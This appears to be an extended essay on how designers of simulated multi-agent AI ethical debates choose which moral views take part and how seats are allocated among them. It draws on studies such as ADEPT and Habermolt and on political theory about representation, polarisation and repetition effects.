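# Choosing which moral views get seats in a simulated ethical debate

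## What a seat is and what has to be decided

In a simulated ethical debate, several AI agents argue about a moral question, each speaking for a different moral view. The question might be how a hospital should ration ventilators, or whether a country should finish building a nuclear plant. The agents run on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They argue for a few rounds and usually finish with a vote or a joint statement.

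*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) described an automated "moral parliament" that could steer a powerful AI. A simulated group with differing values deliberates, negotiates and votes, and the AI follows the outcome. Researchers have since built debates about medical dilemmas, debates that imitate public deliberation, and a website on which agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Somebody has to decide who takes part in each of these systems. Elections mostly decide this in a national parliament, but the designer of a simulated debate often chooses the members by writing a list, and can change it in a minute.

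The designer assigns seats. A seat is one agent's place in the debate and normally comes with a turn to speak and a vote.

### How a debate runs

Each agent's words come from a trained language model, called the base model, which several agents often share. A persona, a set of written instructions that the designer gives the base model, makes one agent speak as a utilitarian and another as a nurse.

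*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) introduced ADEPT, a system of this kind for medical dilemmas. Its personas are defined in editable plain text files that list their moral commitments, preferred questions and reading matter. Six personas go through three rounds: opening statements, rebuttals, and a secret ballot on a fixed list of policies. ADEPT logs every line so that outsiders can trace who said what and why. Zohny's plain-language account of the system, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, puts this feature first.

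In a simulated debate, a program sends the base model one persona and the transcript so far. The model returns a speech, the program adds it to the transcript, and the next persona has its turn. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, ran six-agent debates this way, each with three rounds and a random speaking order. They also polled each agent before the debate and after every round, and kept the answers out of the conversation, so they had a record of the agents' positions separate from their speeches.

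The designer also has to decide who reads whose speeches, because an agent whose speeches reach nobody can't influence the debate. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit for simulated groups in which the designer chooses a "structure" that fixes how information passes between agents, and can add a moderator to summarise.

Debates also end in different ways, and the ending affects how often the agents agree. In the set-up of *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), two agents each give one of five verdicts with reasons, and the debate stops when they agree or after four rounds. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) compared several endings for debates among three stakeholders. With a fixed list of actions and three rounds of plain argument, 6 per cent of debates reached full consensus. Letting the agents propose new actions and a moderator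 draft a synthesis raised that only to 9 per cent. When the agents then saw the synthesis, none rejected it outright, but full consensus fell to zero because every agent wanted a different change. In the last version, the agents had to accept or reject a single proposal that incorporated those changes, and 78 of 82 debates ended in unanimity. Much of the rise from 6 to 95 per cent presumably comes from the drafting and the ballot rather than from moral persuasion, since an agent that asked for one amendment and got it has little reason to choose "reject".

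The shared base model also means that ten seats do not provide ten independent opinions. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, studied 1,980 five-agent debates on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies (groups of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who study a public question). The agents scored about as well as human deliberators on measures such as respect and justification, but their groups showed only about a third of the diversity of perspective found in human assemblies. Using a wider range of models may not help much. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, studied a public platform on which each agent represents one real user. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without first interviewing their users on the topic began with the same phrase. Agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably on more varied models, produced opinions just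 as similar to one another. A six-to-four vote in a simulated debate is therefore weaker evidence than the same vote among people, because a single bias from the models' training can influence several votes.

### Roster, kind of view, number of seats

A designer has to decide three things before the debate starts. The most obvious is the roster, the list of views that take part. A view left off the roster gets no seat, whatever rule the designer uses to allocate seats.

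What counts as a view is easier to overlook, and it varies widely between existing systems. In *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023), the standard views are moral theories: utilitarianism (based on total welfare), deontology (based on duties and rules) and virtue ethics (based on character). The paper also suggests seats for a company's investors, customers and executives, who have interests rather than theories. Zohny's panels mix the kinds, seating a consequentialist (who judges acts by their results) with an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a Catholic bioethicist. On Habermolt, a view is whatever an individual user thinks.

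Another proposal for human assemblies, made by the political scientists Dryzek and Niemeyer in *Discursive Representation* (2008), is to represent discourses. A discourse in their sense is a shared set of concepts, assumptions and judgements through which people understand an issue. They list at least four on criminal justice, in which crime is a product of the criminal's psychopathology, a rational choice, the result of social causes, or a sign that the offender has lost his place in society. Each comes with its own remedy, from retribution to restorative justice. They warn against confusing discourses with groups. More than one discourse bears on women's interests, for instance, so a seat "for women" doesn't determine what its holder will say.

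The kind of view limits which ways of sharing out seats make sense. A person can be 30 per cent confident that utilitarianism is correct, but it is much less clear what 30 per cent confidence in an intensive-care nurse would mean. Sharing out seats by head count is easier for nurses than for deontologists, because a health service knows how many nurses it employs, while counting deontologists requires a survey and a decision about which answers make a person a deontologist. Hendrycks's short sketch switches between two kinds of parliament, starting with stakeholders who represent different values and later giving each moral theory delegates according to how likely people think it is to be true.

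The last decision is the seat rule, which sets how many seats each view on the roster gets. Designers who agree on the roster can still disagree about this rule. The main candidates are equal seats, seats in proportion to how many people hold each view, guaranteed or extra seats for small or disadvantaged groups, and seats in proportion to credence, the probability a person assigns to a theory being correct.

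### Voice and vote

A seat usually gives a view a voice and a vote. The voice is the chance to present arguments to the other agents and to whoever reads the transcript, and the vote is weight in the result. A view with four of the ten seats gets four speeches in each round and four votes at the end.

Nothing forces voice and vote to go together. In the design of Ouwerx and colleagues, each theory has exactly one delegate. Every delegate drafts an answer to the question, and each draft then passes through all the other delegates, who revise it towards their own theories. Up to this point the theories have equal voice. Then every delegate scores every finished answer between 0 and 1 for its fit with the delegate's theory, and the system adds up the scores after multiplying each by the credence in that theory. The total for an answer A is

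S(A) = w₁s₁(A) + w₂s₂(A) + … + wₙsₙ(A),

where sⱼ(A) is the score from theory j and wⱼ is the credence in that theory. The answer with the highest total wins.

Some made-up numbers show how much the weights can do. Suppose there are three theories and two answers. The first answer is the favourite of theory 1 and scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The second is a compromise and scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With equal weights of one third, the totals are 0.40 and 0.73, and the compromise wins. With credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the totals are 0.68 and 0.60, and theory 1 gets its favourite. The delegates wrote the same drafts and gave the same scores both times. (Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring step, so there is no evidence yet on how well the full procedure works.)

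Habermolt separates voice from vote in another way. Each agent submits an opinion on its user's behalf, and it can also write a candidate group statement if an important position seems to be missing. Every agent then ranks all the candidates, and the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates pair by pair, picks the winner. Writing a statement gives an agent more voice, but its ranking counts the same as every other agent's.

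A designer could also give a view speaking time but no vote. Dryzek and Niemeyer use the example of the Devil's Advocate, the official who argued against proposed saints in the Catholic Church, to suggest that a body may reason better when it includes a view that nobody holds. It would be odd to give such a view a vote, but it could have a speech in every round.

Voice and vote cannot be fully separated, because speeches can change votes. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite experiments by Weaver and colleagues in which the weight of a message depended more on how often it was repeated than on how many people put it forward. If language-model agents respond in the same way, one seat that speaks often could have as much influence as several, so equalising votes without equalising speaking time would not equalise influence.

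### What the debate is for

People want at least three things from these debates, and we have no reason to expect one allocation of seats to suit them all.

A person may have to act while unsure which moral theory is right, a condition philosophers call moral uncertainty. She can be unsure whether eating meat is wrong, much as she can be unsure whether it will rain. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes that she act on the decision of an imagined parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The vote matters a great deal for this purpose, and the weights are her own. The number of utilitarians in the country is relevant only if it changes how confident she is in utilitarianism.

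A government might instead want to know what its citizens would conclude if they talked a question through. If a third of the public holds a view, it should then have about a third of the seats, however little credence the designer gives it. An advantage of this approach is that its estimates can be checked against real people, but so far they have matched poorly. Jang and colleagues put eight policy questions to 640 Korean personas and compared the answers with national surveys. Across demographic groups, the average gap was 29 percentage points.

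Jang and colleagues then simulated a real deliberation from 2017, in which a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 59.3 per cent before the final three-day session and 59.2 per cent after it. With all six models they tried, the simulation ended with a majority for halting construction. The problem was how the agents answered once they had seats. A better seat rule would hardly have helped, since Jang and colleagues had already drawn the agents from real respondents' records to match the panel on initial opinion, sex and age.

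The remaining purpose is to bring out arguments. A hospital ethics committee may want only the considerations on each side before its members decide, without a verdict or a forecast. The Uehiro Oxford Institute account recommends ADEPT for this kind of use, as a laboratory for mapping a disagreement rather than a source of authoritative answers. Here, whether a view is heard matters far more than how many votes it has. Dryzek and Niemeyer's account of how criticism improves policy likewise calls for every vantage point to be present, regardless of how many people hold it. One good advocate might be enough for each view, and a fourth agent with the same persona would probably repeat much of what the other three had said. It is still unclear whether agents give the arguments that people with those views would give. Jang and colleagues found varied arguments for both sides in their transcripts,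 but they had no benchmark of human arguments.

The purpose may also affect how firmly each agent should hold its view. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest choosing members who draw on several discourses for a forum that delivers a verdict, as a jury does, and members strongly committed to one discourse for a forum that has to come up with ideas. They call these suggestions speculative, but they would be easy to test with personas, since a designer can write a dogmatic utilitarian as easily as a hesitant one.

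A single debate often produces both a transcript and a tally, and people can easily use the tally for a purpose that the seats do not suit. For example, Zohny's two panels on ventilator rationing each voted four to two, but because each of six hand-picked personas had one seat, those votes do not measure public opinion or anyone's credence.

### Five views and ten seats

The following invented case is simple enough to try every seat rule on. A designer has ten seats to fill from a roster of five views, A to E. A survey gives the share of the population that holds each view, and the designer has assigned a credence to each. The debate ends with a vote on one motion, which only A and B support.

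| View | Share of population | Designer's credence | Position on the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 46% | For |
| B | 14% | 26% | For |
| C | 20% | 15% | Against |
| D | 36% | 4% | Against |
| E | 18% | 9% | Against |

Each seat carries one speech per round and one vote, and every agent votes according to its view. The motion needs at least six of the ten votes to pass. The designer finds View A the most credible, though it has the fewest followers, and View D the least credible, though it has the most.

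## How the list of views is drawn up

The five views in that example were already chosen. In a real debate, someone has to find them first. Designers have looked in ethics textbooks, religious and cultural traditions, and research on what people think, and among the people with a stake in the decision.

### Textbook theories

In 2023, Ouwerx and colleagues designed a parliament with seats for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They give little argument for this choice, since a delegate can represent any theory or stance the designer wants. In their example, twenty people are on a desert island with too little food. The deontologist wants equal shares, because everyone has an equal right to food. The utilitarian would feed people according to how much they can help the group survive, and the virtue ethicist would give food to those in need, because protecting the weak is virtuous.

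The three theories in the example give three different answers, which makes for a lively debate, but other theories could raise questions that the example leaves out. A contractualist, who thinks that right acts follow rules people could agree on, might ask what rule the twenty would accept before anyone knew who would fall ill. A libertarian might ask who gathered the food.

We can compare the trio with what philosophers believe. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 philosophers, 23 per cent of those invited. On what makes acts right, 32.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards deontology, 30.6 per cent towards consequentialism (the family that includes utilitarianism) and 37.0 per cent towards virtue ethics, while 18.2 per cent gave some other answer. The figures add up to more than 100 because people could endorse several options.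 Only about two thirds endorsed exactly one of the three.

The trio is a decent first draft, since each family has a large following and none dominates. But it has no delegate for philosophers who think several theories are each partly right, and such a delegate would argue differently from the other three. On the island, it could support equal shares and then abandon them if somebody was starving, without conceding that its view was wrong.

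The survey is a poor guide to what else is missing, because its options were the same three families. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers, who ran the survey, accept the complaint that their options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. They also included no questions from non-Western traditions, because they could not find any that were familiar to enough respondents and worked as multiple choice.

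Other designers' lists differ. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system for teaching ethics in which students talk with three agents, one each for care ethics (which starts from relationships and responsibilities of care), deontology and pragmatic ethics. Its designers wanted a comprehensive and diverse set of perspectives. Only deontology is on both lists, so a student could finish the course without meeting an agent assigned to defend utilitarianism.

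### Religious and cultural traditions

Many people get their ethics from a religion or a culture rather than from a theory, and a designer can't count on the agents to mention either unprompted. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that language models recognise religion in abstract questions about existence but underuse it in everyday moral reasoning, such as about grief or relationships. According to *JaleesBench* (2026), which summarises that work, the study compared 27 models' answers to 150 everyday questions with what surveyed people expected. An intensive-care nurse persona will probably not mention her faith unless the designer writes it in.

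One remedy is to give each tradition its own seat, but then someone has to speak for it. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives seats to five regions of the world, not including Latin America, and invents one person to speak for each. The West's speaker is a 29-year-old urban planner from Amsterdam who cycles to work and whose listed values include individual rights and utilitarianism. The Middle East's is a woman from Amman with a small catering business. One person can't represent all the moral views in a region. A Baptist in Alabama, for example, is as Western as the planner but would disagree with her about a good deal.

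The evidence that these seats help is mixed. Tan and colleagues tested them on questions about food, festivals, etiquette and other customs. With GPT-4o in English, a panel of judge agents representing different cultures rated 86 per cent of the debated answers free of cultural bias, against 69 per cent of the model's direct answers. When eight models each judged the answers alone, four rated the debated answers clearly better, three rated them about the same and one rated them worse. Neutral answers about customs are also weak evidence that a tradition would get a fair hearing in a moral dispute.

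The problem of the single spokesman is worse for a religion with a long history of internal argument. *Toward Inclusive Educational AI* (2025) uses an "Islamic Agent" told to cite the Quran, the Hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) and scholars like Al-Ghazali. But Averroes, another major Muslim thinker, wrote a book against Al-Ghazali's attack on philosophy. Islamic law also has several schools, and *JaleesBench* describes a test covering seven of them on which the best model got only 68 per cent of answers right. Giving each school its own agent would therefore not guarantee that the agents described the schools correctly. A designer with only one seat could at least name the school that the agent represents, so that nobody mistakes its views for those of the whole religion.

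Designers also have to decide how finely to divide each tradition. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), a study of how models treat different faiths, used a list of 14 religions and denominations, with separate entries for Sunni and Shiite Muslims but one each for Jews and Hindus. The researchers left out Eastern Orthodox Christianity and the historically Black Protestant churches so that Christianity would not weigh too heavily in the comparisons. That is reasonable in a study that compares religions in pairs, but in a debate it would exclude both groups because the list already had many Christian entries, regardless of what they had to say on the question.

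### The people a decision affects

A roster can also start from the decision itself. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for policy debates, designed with United Nations staff and partners in mind. The system turns a description of a policy problem into a list of stakeholders. By default, a language model proposes which demographic differences matter and which value system each persona should have, but users can supply both. The designers' minimum standard is a roster that includes the prominent conflicting voices. Language models underuse religion when they give advice and may do the same when they write rosters, so religious stakeholders are an obvious group to check for.

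Political theorists have a more demanding standard, the all-affected principle, which says that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, describes a difficulty that the philosopher Robert Goodin raised in 2007. Whom a decision affects often depends on the outcome, so if only the people actually affected may vote, nobody can tell who they are until the vote is over. For example, if the government finishes a half-built nuclear plant, the neighbours live with the risk of an accident, but if it cancels the plant, the builders lose their jobs.

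Goodin would include everyone whom some possible decision could affect. That covers both neighbours and builders, but it is hard to limit the group to them, because the money for the plant could also pay for hospitals or for flood defences on another continent. Goodin accepts that, ideally, almost everyone alive would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made. Not everyone reads the principle so broadly. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) lists the choice between actual, probable and possible effects among the questions that any full version has to answer.

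Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle as a way to draw boundaries, but on Goodin's reading it sets none. A vote of all humanity is impossible, so some smaller group has to decide, and the principle gives no way to tell which group comes closest to the ideal.

Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, tries to rescue the principle by counting only essential interests, which are people's interests in governing and developing their own lives, and by giving people a say in proportion to how much a decision affects those interests. This excludes trivial effects, but I doubt that it excludes merely possible ones, because a person whom the flood defences would have saved has as essential an interest as anyone.

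A narrower rule would include only people bound by the resulting law, which leaves out those in the next country who live downwind of the plant. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties with even the best version of that rule and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

If the options in a simulated debate are fixed, the designer can go through them one at a time, ask whose life each would change substantially, and give all of those people seats. This method fails if the agents can invent new options, as they could in some of the stakeholder debates in *Narration-of-Thought*. A compromise can burden someone who has no seat because none of the earlier options affected him, so the designer would need to revisit the list of seats whenever an agent proposed a new option.

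Seating too many groups is also a problem. Goodin thinks it harmless to include people with nothing at stake, since they would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that real people vote on prejudices and on preferences about other people's lives. Agents that share a base model may be worse, because the votes of those with nothing at stake could all be biased in the same direction.

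A deeper mismatch is that the all-affected principle is about a right to take part, while the agents in a simulated debate only speak for others. Lagerspetz points out that future generations cannot take part in anything today. At most someone can speak for them, which he regards as a way to improve decisions rather than a form of participation. Likewise, an agent that speaks for nurses gives no nurse a say, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn users not to treat their system's results as a consultation with the population. On the other hand, the designer can seat children, animals or people not yet born as easily as nurses.

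### Views found by research

The remaining method is to find out which views exist before deciding whom to seat. Dryzek and Niemeyer recommend this for discourses, which are shared ways of understanding an issue. They describe a technique called Q methodology, which works as follows.

1. Researchers collect several hundred statements about the issue from discussion groups, letters pages, talk radio, speeches and blogs.
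2. They cut the collection down to between 35 and 60. To keep it varied, they can sort the statements by what each is about (what exists, who can act, what motives people have, how people relate to one another, which metaphors fit) and take some from every category.
3. A sample of people, perhaps several hundred, ranks the statements from "most agree" to "most disagree".
4. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for patterns shared by many rankings, reduces them to a few typical ones. Each typical ranking is a discourse.
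5. The researchers calculate how closely each person's ranking correlates with each discourse. This number is the person's loading, and the people with the highest loadings on a discourse are good candidates to represent it.

One British study of local sustainability used 36 statements. One of them, about who can act, was "We all have to take responsibility for environmental problems."

Dryzek and Niemeyer's main example comes from Russia in the late 1990s, where the method yielded three discourses. A loading of 100 on a discourse would mean perfect agreement with it.

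| Discourse | Content | Highest loading | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chastened democracy | Still committed to democracy despite the political disasters of the time | 70 | A public relations manager who described herself as a liberal |
| Reactionary antiliberalism | Regretted the end of the Soviet Union and opposed what replaced it | 59 | A teacher who described himself as a Russian nationalist |
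| Authoritarian development | Disliked both the Soviet Union and the present, and wanted a better economy under a disciplined autocracy | 60 | A student who described herself as a nonpartisan atheist, and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics |

The great advantage of the method is that it finds views such as authoritarian development, which a designer working from an ethics textbook would not have thought of. A list of occupations would have missed this view too, since a student and a construction worker tied as its best representatives. Researchers have already built personas for simulated assemblies in a related way, by clustering survey answers.

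Q methodology misses any view that nobody in the sample holds, however good the arguments for it, so it suits a debate about what the public thinks better than one about which theory is true. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that different methods may produce different lists, much as different electoral systems produce different parties. Opinion surveys are cheap but miss marginal discourses that the survey designers didn't anticipate, while in-depth interviews can bring out views that have not yet fully formed. When the lists differ, Dryzek and Niemeyer see no problem in seating views from both.

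Squaring a loading in the table gives the share of the variation in a person's ranking that the discourse accounts for. This is only 49 per cent for the public relations manager and 35 or 36 per cent for the others. So even the best representatives in the study held many views outside the discourse they would have represented. A designer who wrote a persona directly from the discourse could get a purer advocate than any of the Russians interviewed.

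It isn't obvious that seats should go only to strong adherents of one discourse. Dryzek and Niemeyer worry that this looks "a bit like selecting for extremism", because most people draw on several. They suggest matching the type of member to the forum's task, running separate chambers for committed members and for mixed members, who draw on several discourses, or having committed members make their case to mixed members, who then decide. Citizens' juries already work rather like this last option, except that organisers pick jurors who have no side rather than jurors who sympathise with several.

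Agents that mix views would be easy to write, but they make it harder to count each view's seats. In the ten-seat example, View A supports the motion and View C opposes it. An agent that draws on both might count as half a seat for each, and nobody could predict its vote from its persona. That unpredictability is an advantage in a jury, because the arguments could then affect the agent's vote.

### Keeping views out

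Designers sometimes exclude a view deliberately rather than by oversight. They may think it unreasonable, implausible or cruel, and these objections don't all justify the same response.

The best-known account of unreasonable views comes from the philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He expected free societies always to contain conflicting moral and religious doctrines that thoughtful people hold in good faith, and he called this reasonable pluralism. Reasonable people, in his sense, offer others fair terms of cooperation and accept that sincere people can judge hard questions differently. Someone can pass this test while holding a false doctrine. A utilitarian and a Catholic bioethicist could both pass, but someone who wants the state to suppress every rival faith would fail. Rawls was asking to whom a society must be able to justify its basic political principles, so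 a designer who uses his test to decide who may speak in a debate needs further argument.

In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) proposes a stricter filter, a universal moral threshold that arguments must pass before entering the deliberation. The system is only a design so far. A language model would learn the threshold from works of moral philosophy that reject relativism, and from cases where a respectable principle leads to an indefensible result. Meritocracy and egalitarianism would both pass, but a preference for discriminating against religious minorities would fail, as would the claim that undocumented immigrants have no right to basic protections.

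The filter applies to individual arguments, so it can admit a theory but exclude some of its conclusions. Utilitarians, for example, could not argue for killing one patient to give his organs to five others. Nor could deontologists argue for refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million. Yaacov places that refusal outside the boundaries of morality, even though he grants that deontology supports it.

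There is a good case for some filter, because a program will give a persona to any view. Including a cruel view in the debate presents cruelty as a respectable option, and the view may even win votes. But it is a problem to filter views by their verdicts on cases like the organs and the million, because philosophers use those cases to argue about which theory is right. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 56 per cent said that one should not push a man off a footbridge to save five people, and 22 per cent said one should. Yaacov's threshold makes refusal inadmissible at some number between five and a million, so whoever picks that number has settled every debate above it.

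The same thing can happen with a filter for implausible views. In the ten-seat example, with two seats for each of the five views, the motion fails by six votes to four. Suppose the designer first removes every view to which she gives less than 10 per cent credence. This excludes views D and E, which are held by 54 per cent of the population. If she then divides the ten seats as evenly as possible among A, B and C, the motion gets at least six votes and passes.

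How much exclusion makes sense depends on what the debate is for. Leaving a cruel but popular view out of a forecast of public opinion makes the forecast less accurate. A committee that wants to hear arguments may find it useful to hear a bad one and the reply to it, and the designer can include the view in the discussion without giving it a vote. Someone deciding under moral uncertainty has little need to exclude implausible theories, because she can give them very little weight. The case for exclusion seems strongest when a view is cruel and the vote will decide what happens to real people.

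### Who may draw up the list

In many of these systems, the researchers wrote the list themselves. That is fine for an experiment, but less acceptable once a hospital or a ministry acts on the result. Putting the list to a vote doesn't solve the problem, because someone must first decide who may vote, someone must decide who makes that decision, and so on without end. Lagerspetz makes this point about democracy in general.

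Dryzek and Niemeyer consider the objection that their method replaces politics with social science and so risks "empowering an unaccountable social scientific elite". They reply that citizens' assemblies already depend on social science, because organisers who set quotas for age or education rely on theories about which characteristics shape people's opinions. This is true, but it shows only that assemblies have the same problem, and Dryzek and Niemeyer concede that the problem remains.

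Dryzek and Niemeyer's practical suggestions are more helpful. Researchers can use only statements from ordinary political language, describe each discourse in plain words, and ask the people with high loadings on it whether the description fits them. Those people can choose their own representative. Citizens can decide which statements to include and how to interpret the interviews, with the social scientists as technical advisers. The researchers can also answer questions at a public hearing. Dryzek and Niemeyer would draw the hearing's panel from the larger pool of participants, because the chosen representatives would be judging the procedure that picked them.

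They add a check on the debate itself. Representatives may change their minds, but they have to justify the change in terms that make sense within the discourse they represent. An environmentalist who switches from talking about the value of nature to talking about its economic benefits may fail this test. Anyone with a transcript could apply the test to an agent.

Much of this carries over to simulated debates when the list comes from research, since real people did the ranking and can say whether a persona sounds like them. A designer could also show the "Islamic Agent" to Muslims from several schools before using it. This is harder to apply when a language model writes the list, because no group of people made the choice. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues want experts in the policy area to interpret the agents' reasoning rather than trust it directly. That is sensible, but it brings back the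 experts the critics complained about.

Designers can at least make their choices visible. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system with an explicit setting for the ethical framework of the agent that judges the arguments. ADEPT similarly defines its debaters in editable persona files. Critics who can see the list still have no power over it, but those with access to the system can easily rerun the debate with a list of their own. If the result changes, the people who want to act on the first debate will have to defend the list it used.

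## Equal seats for every view

The simplest seat rule gives every view on the designer's list the same number of seats. It requires no survey and no estimate of which theory is true. ADEPT, for example, gives one seat to each of its six personas.

In the ten-seat example, each of the five views gets two seats. Only A and B support the motion, so it gets four of the ten votes and fails. The number of seats doesn't depend on either column of figures in the table. Views A and D get the same number, although A has 46 per cent of the designer's credence and D has 4 per cent, and D has three times as many followers as A. Anyone who defends equal seats has to explain why neither difference should matter.

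### Why numbers might not matter

The best defence comes from Dryzek and Niemeyer, who were writing about human assemblies. They draw on a tradition, including John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper, that values democracy partly as a way of finding mistakes. People criticise a policy from many directions before the government adopts it, and again once they can see the results. The argument goes roughly like this:

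1. A debate improves a decision by exposing proposals to criticism.
2. A criticism is no better for having many people behind it.
3. So a debate needs every vantage point from which someone could criticise a proposal, but it doesn't need more speakers for the popular ones.
4. Extra speakers for the popular ones can do harm, because lopsided groups drift towards extremes and because a repeated opinion seems more widespread than it is.
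5. So every view should have roughly the same presence in the debate.

The second premise is plausible for most moral arguments. If a ventilator policy would require staff to disconnect a conscious patient, the committee has to address that objection whether one nurse raises it or forty do. The number of people matters more when they are reporting what happened. Forty nurses who independently describe the same problem on their wards provide better evidence than one. But forty agents with the same base model don't provide independent evidence, so this exception hardly applies to a simulated debate.

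The political theorist Jane Mansbridge reached a similar conclusion about legislatures. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), she wrote that a deliberating body should ideally include at least one person to speak for every group that might contribute something new, such as left-handers when the subject is the design of surgical instruments. In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), she added that deliberation doesn't require a number of legislators "proportional to the numbers of citizens who hold those perspectives", a line that Dryzek and Niemeyer quote.

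Not everyone agrees that each view should get an equal seat. *Four Models of Public Sphere* describes a tradition called representative liberalism, in which even media coverage should roughly follow each party's share of the vote, because larger parties have earned more of a hearing. That principle is harder to apply to a simulated debate, where nobody elected the speakers and the point may be to hear arguments that most voters haven't considered.

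Equal seats also keep the debate short. With proportional seats, a debate needs fifty seats before the exact share of a view held by 2 per cent of the population reaches one. Fifty agents may be cheap to run, but their debate would take a person a long time to read.

### A seat for a view nobody holds

If a view is given a seat for the criticisms it brings, it needs no followers, which is why Dryzek and Niemeyer mention the Devil's Advocate. This Catholic Church official had to look for weak points in the case for a proposed saint before the decision became permanent, but didn't have to believe that the candidate was a fraud. Dryzek and Niemeyer remark in a footnote that saints proliferated after John Paul II abolished the office. He also simplified the rest of the procedure, so abolishing the office may not be the only reason for the increase.

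Listeners may discount a devil's advocate because the speaker is only playing a part. This matters less in a simulated debate, where the utilitarian is playing a part too. A designer could easily add an agent instructed to attack whichever option is ahead.

Giving a devil's advocate the same votes as every other view would be a mistake. Suppose five views have two seats each, and three of them support a motion, so that it passes by six votes to four. A devil's advocate with two seats would vote against it, and the motion would fail on a six-six tie because of an opinion nobody holds.

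### Lopsided groups

The first harm in premise 4 is group polarisation, in which a group tends to finish a discussion with a more extreme version of whatever its members leaned towards at the start. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives an example in which people judge, on a scale from zero to eight, how likely a product is to reach a sales target. A group whose median member starts at six will usually settle on seven, and one whose median member starts at three will usually settle on two.

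Dryzek and Niemeyer rely on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of group polarisation. In *Deliberative Trouble?*, Sunstein (2000) gives two main causes. People adjust their positions to protect their reputation and self-image. They also hear a skewed set of arguments, because if eight of a group's ten members lean one way, most of the arguments will too. It isn't clear that an agent has a reputation to protect, but a one-sided transcript could certainly influence it. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents do shift like this. If their personas never let them change their minds, they can't polarise, and the allocation of seats decides the vote before the debate begins.

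Polarisation is a good reason to seat some opponents, but it doesn't obviously require equal numbers. Some of Sunstein's evidence comes from a study of three-judge panels on a federal appeals court in Washington. The study looked at cases in which a panel's majority had political reasons to dislike a government agency's interpretation of the law. Panels upheld the agency 33 per cent of the time when presidents of one party had appointed all three judges, and 62 per cent of the time when a president of the other party had appointed one of them. Sunstein concedes that this doesn't prove polarisation, but if polarisation is the explanation, a single opponent made a large difference while outnumbered two to one.

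Some evidence also supports equal numbers. Sunstein reports that polarisation weakens, and may even reverse, when a group is evenly split between opposing views and its members are fairly flexible. But this requires equal numbers on each side of the question, which equal seats for each view don't guarantee. In the ten-seat example, the rule splits the group six to four against the motion. If four of the five views had opposed it, the split would have been eight to two. A designer whose main worry is polarisation should instead give five seats to A and B together and five to C, D and E.

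Even that may not be enough, because the agents can share a leaning that isn't in their personas. This apparently happened in Jang and colleagues' simulated panel on nuclear reactors.

An extreme position can be right. Sunstein thinks polarisation probably helped the movement against slavery. But if people changed their views because of who happened to be in the group, the change is weak evidence of which position is better.

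### Repetition and false balance

The other harm in premise 4 is that people can mistake repetition for support. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues tested this in six experiments in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (2007). In one, students read comments from a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners, all in favour of preserving open space. They then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly the whole group supported it.

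| What the students read | Average estimate of the group's support |
|---|---|
| One comment from one homeowner | 4.66 |
| Three comments from one homeowner | 5.43 |
| Three comments from three homeowners | 6.22 |

One man made the group seem more enthusiastic just by repeating himself, even to students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken.

Dryzek and Niemeyer go too far, however, when they cite this research as showing that repetition matters more than the number of speakers. Weaver and colleagues found that one person repeating an opinion three times had on average 90 per cent of the effect of three people, so separate speakers still counted for more. That figure also seems to compare the ratings themselves rather than how much they rose above the rating for a single comment, which was already 75 per cent of the top rating in the table. One person's repetition produced only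 about half the rise that three people produced. The researchers also mostly asked students how popular an opinion was, rather than whether they found it convincing.

More importantly, the finding is also a problem for equal seats. If seats follow population, a popular view gets more speakers and correctly sounds popular. With equal seats, the reader hears as much from View A as from View D and may conclude that they have similar support. This is a form of false balance, treating two positions as evenly matched when one has much more support or evidence. The usual example is a television debate that gives equal time to a climate scientist and someone who denies that the climate is changing.

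A designer can reduce the problem by printing each view's real share of the population at the top of the transcript. Weaver and colleagues' other experiments suggest that this would help, though perhaps not for long. In one, students read comments by a party member who wanted a more moderate position on abortion. When he belonged to an invented Belgian party, repeating the comment raised the students' average estimate of support for his view within the party from 43 to 63 per cent. When he was a Republican, and the students already knew roughly where the party stood, repetition made no significant difference. But in another experiment, about a campus issue on which students knew the general opinion, the effect came back after they spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article. So it would be sensible to print the figures next to the final vote as well.

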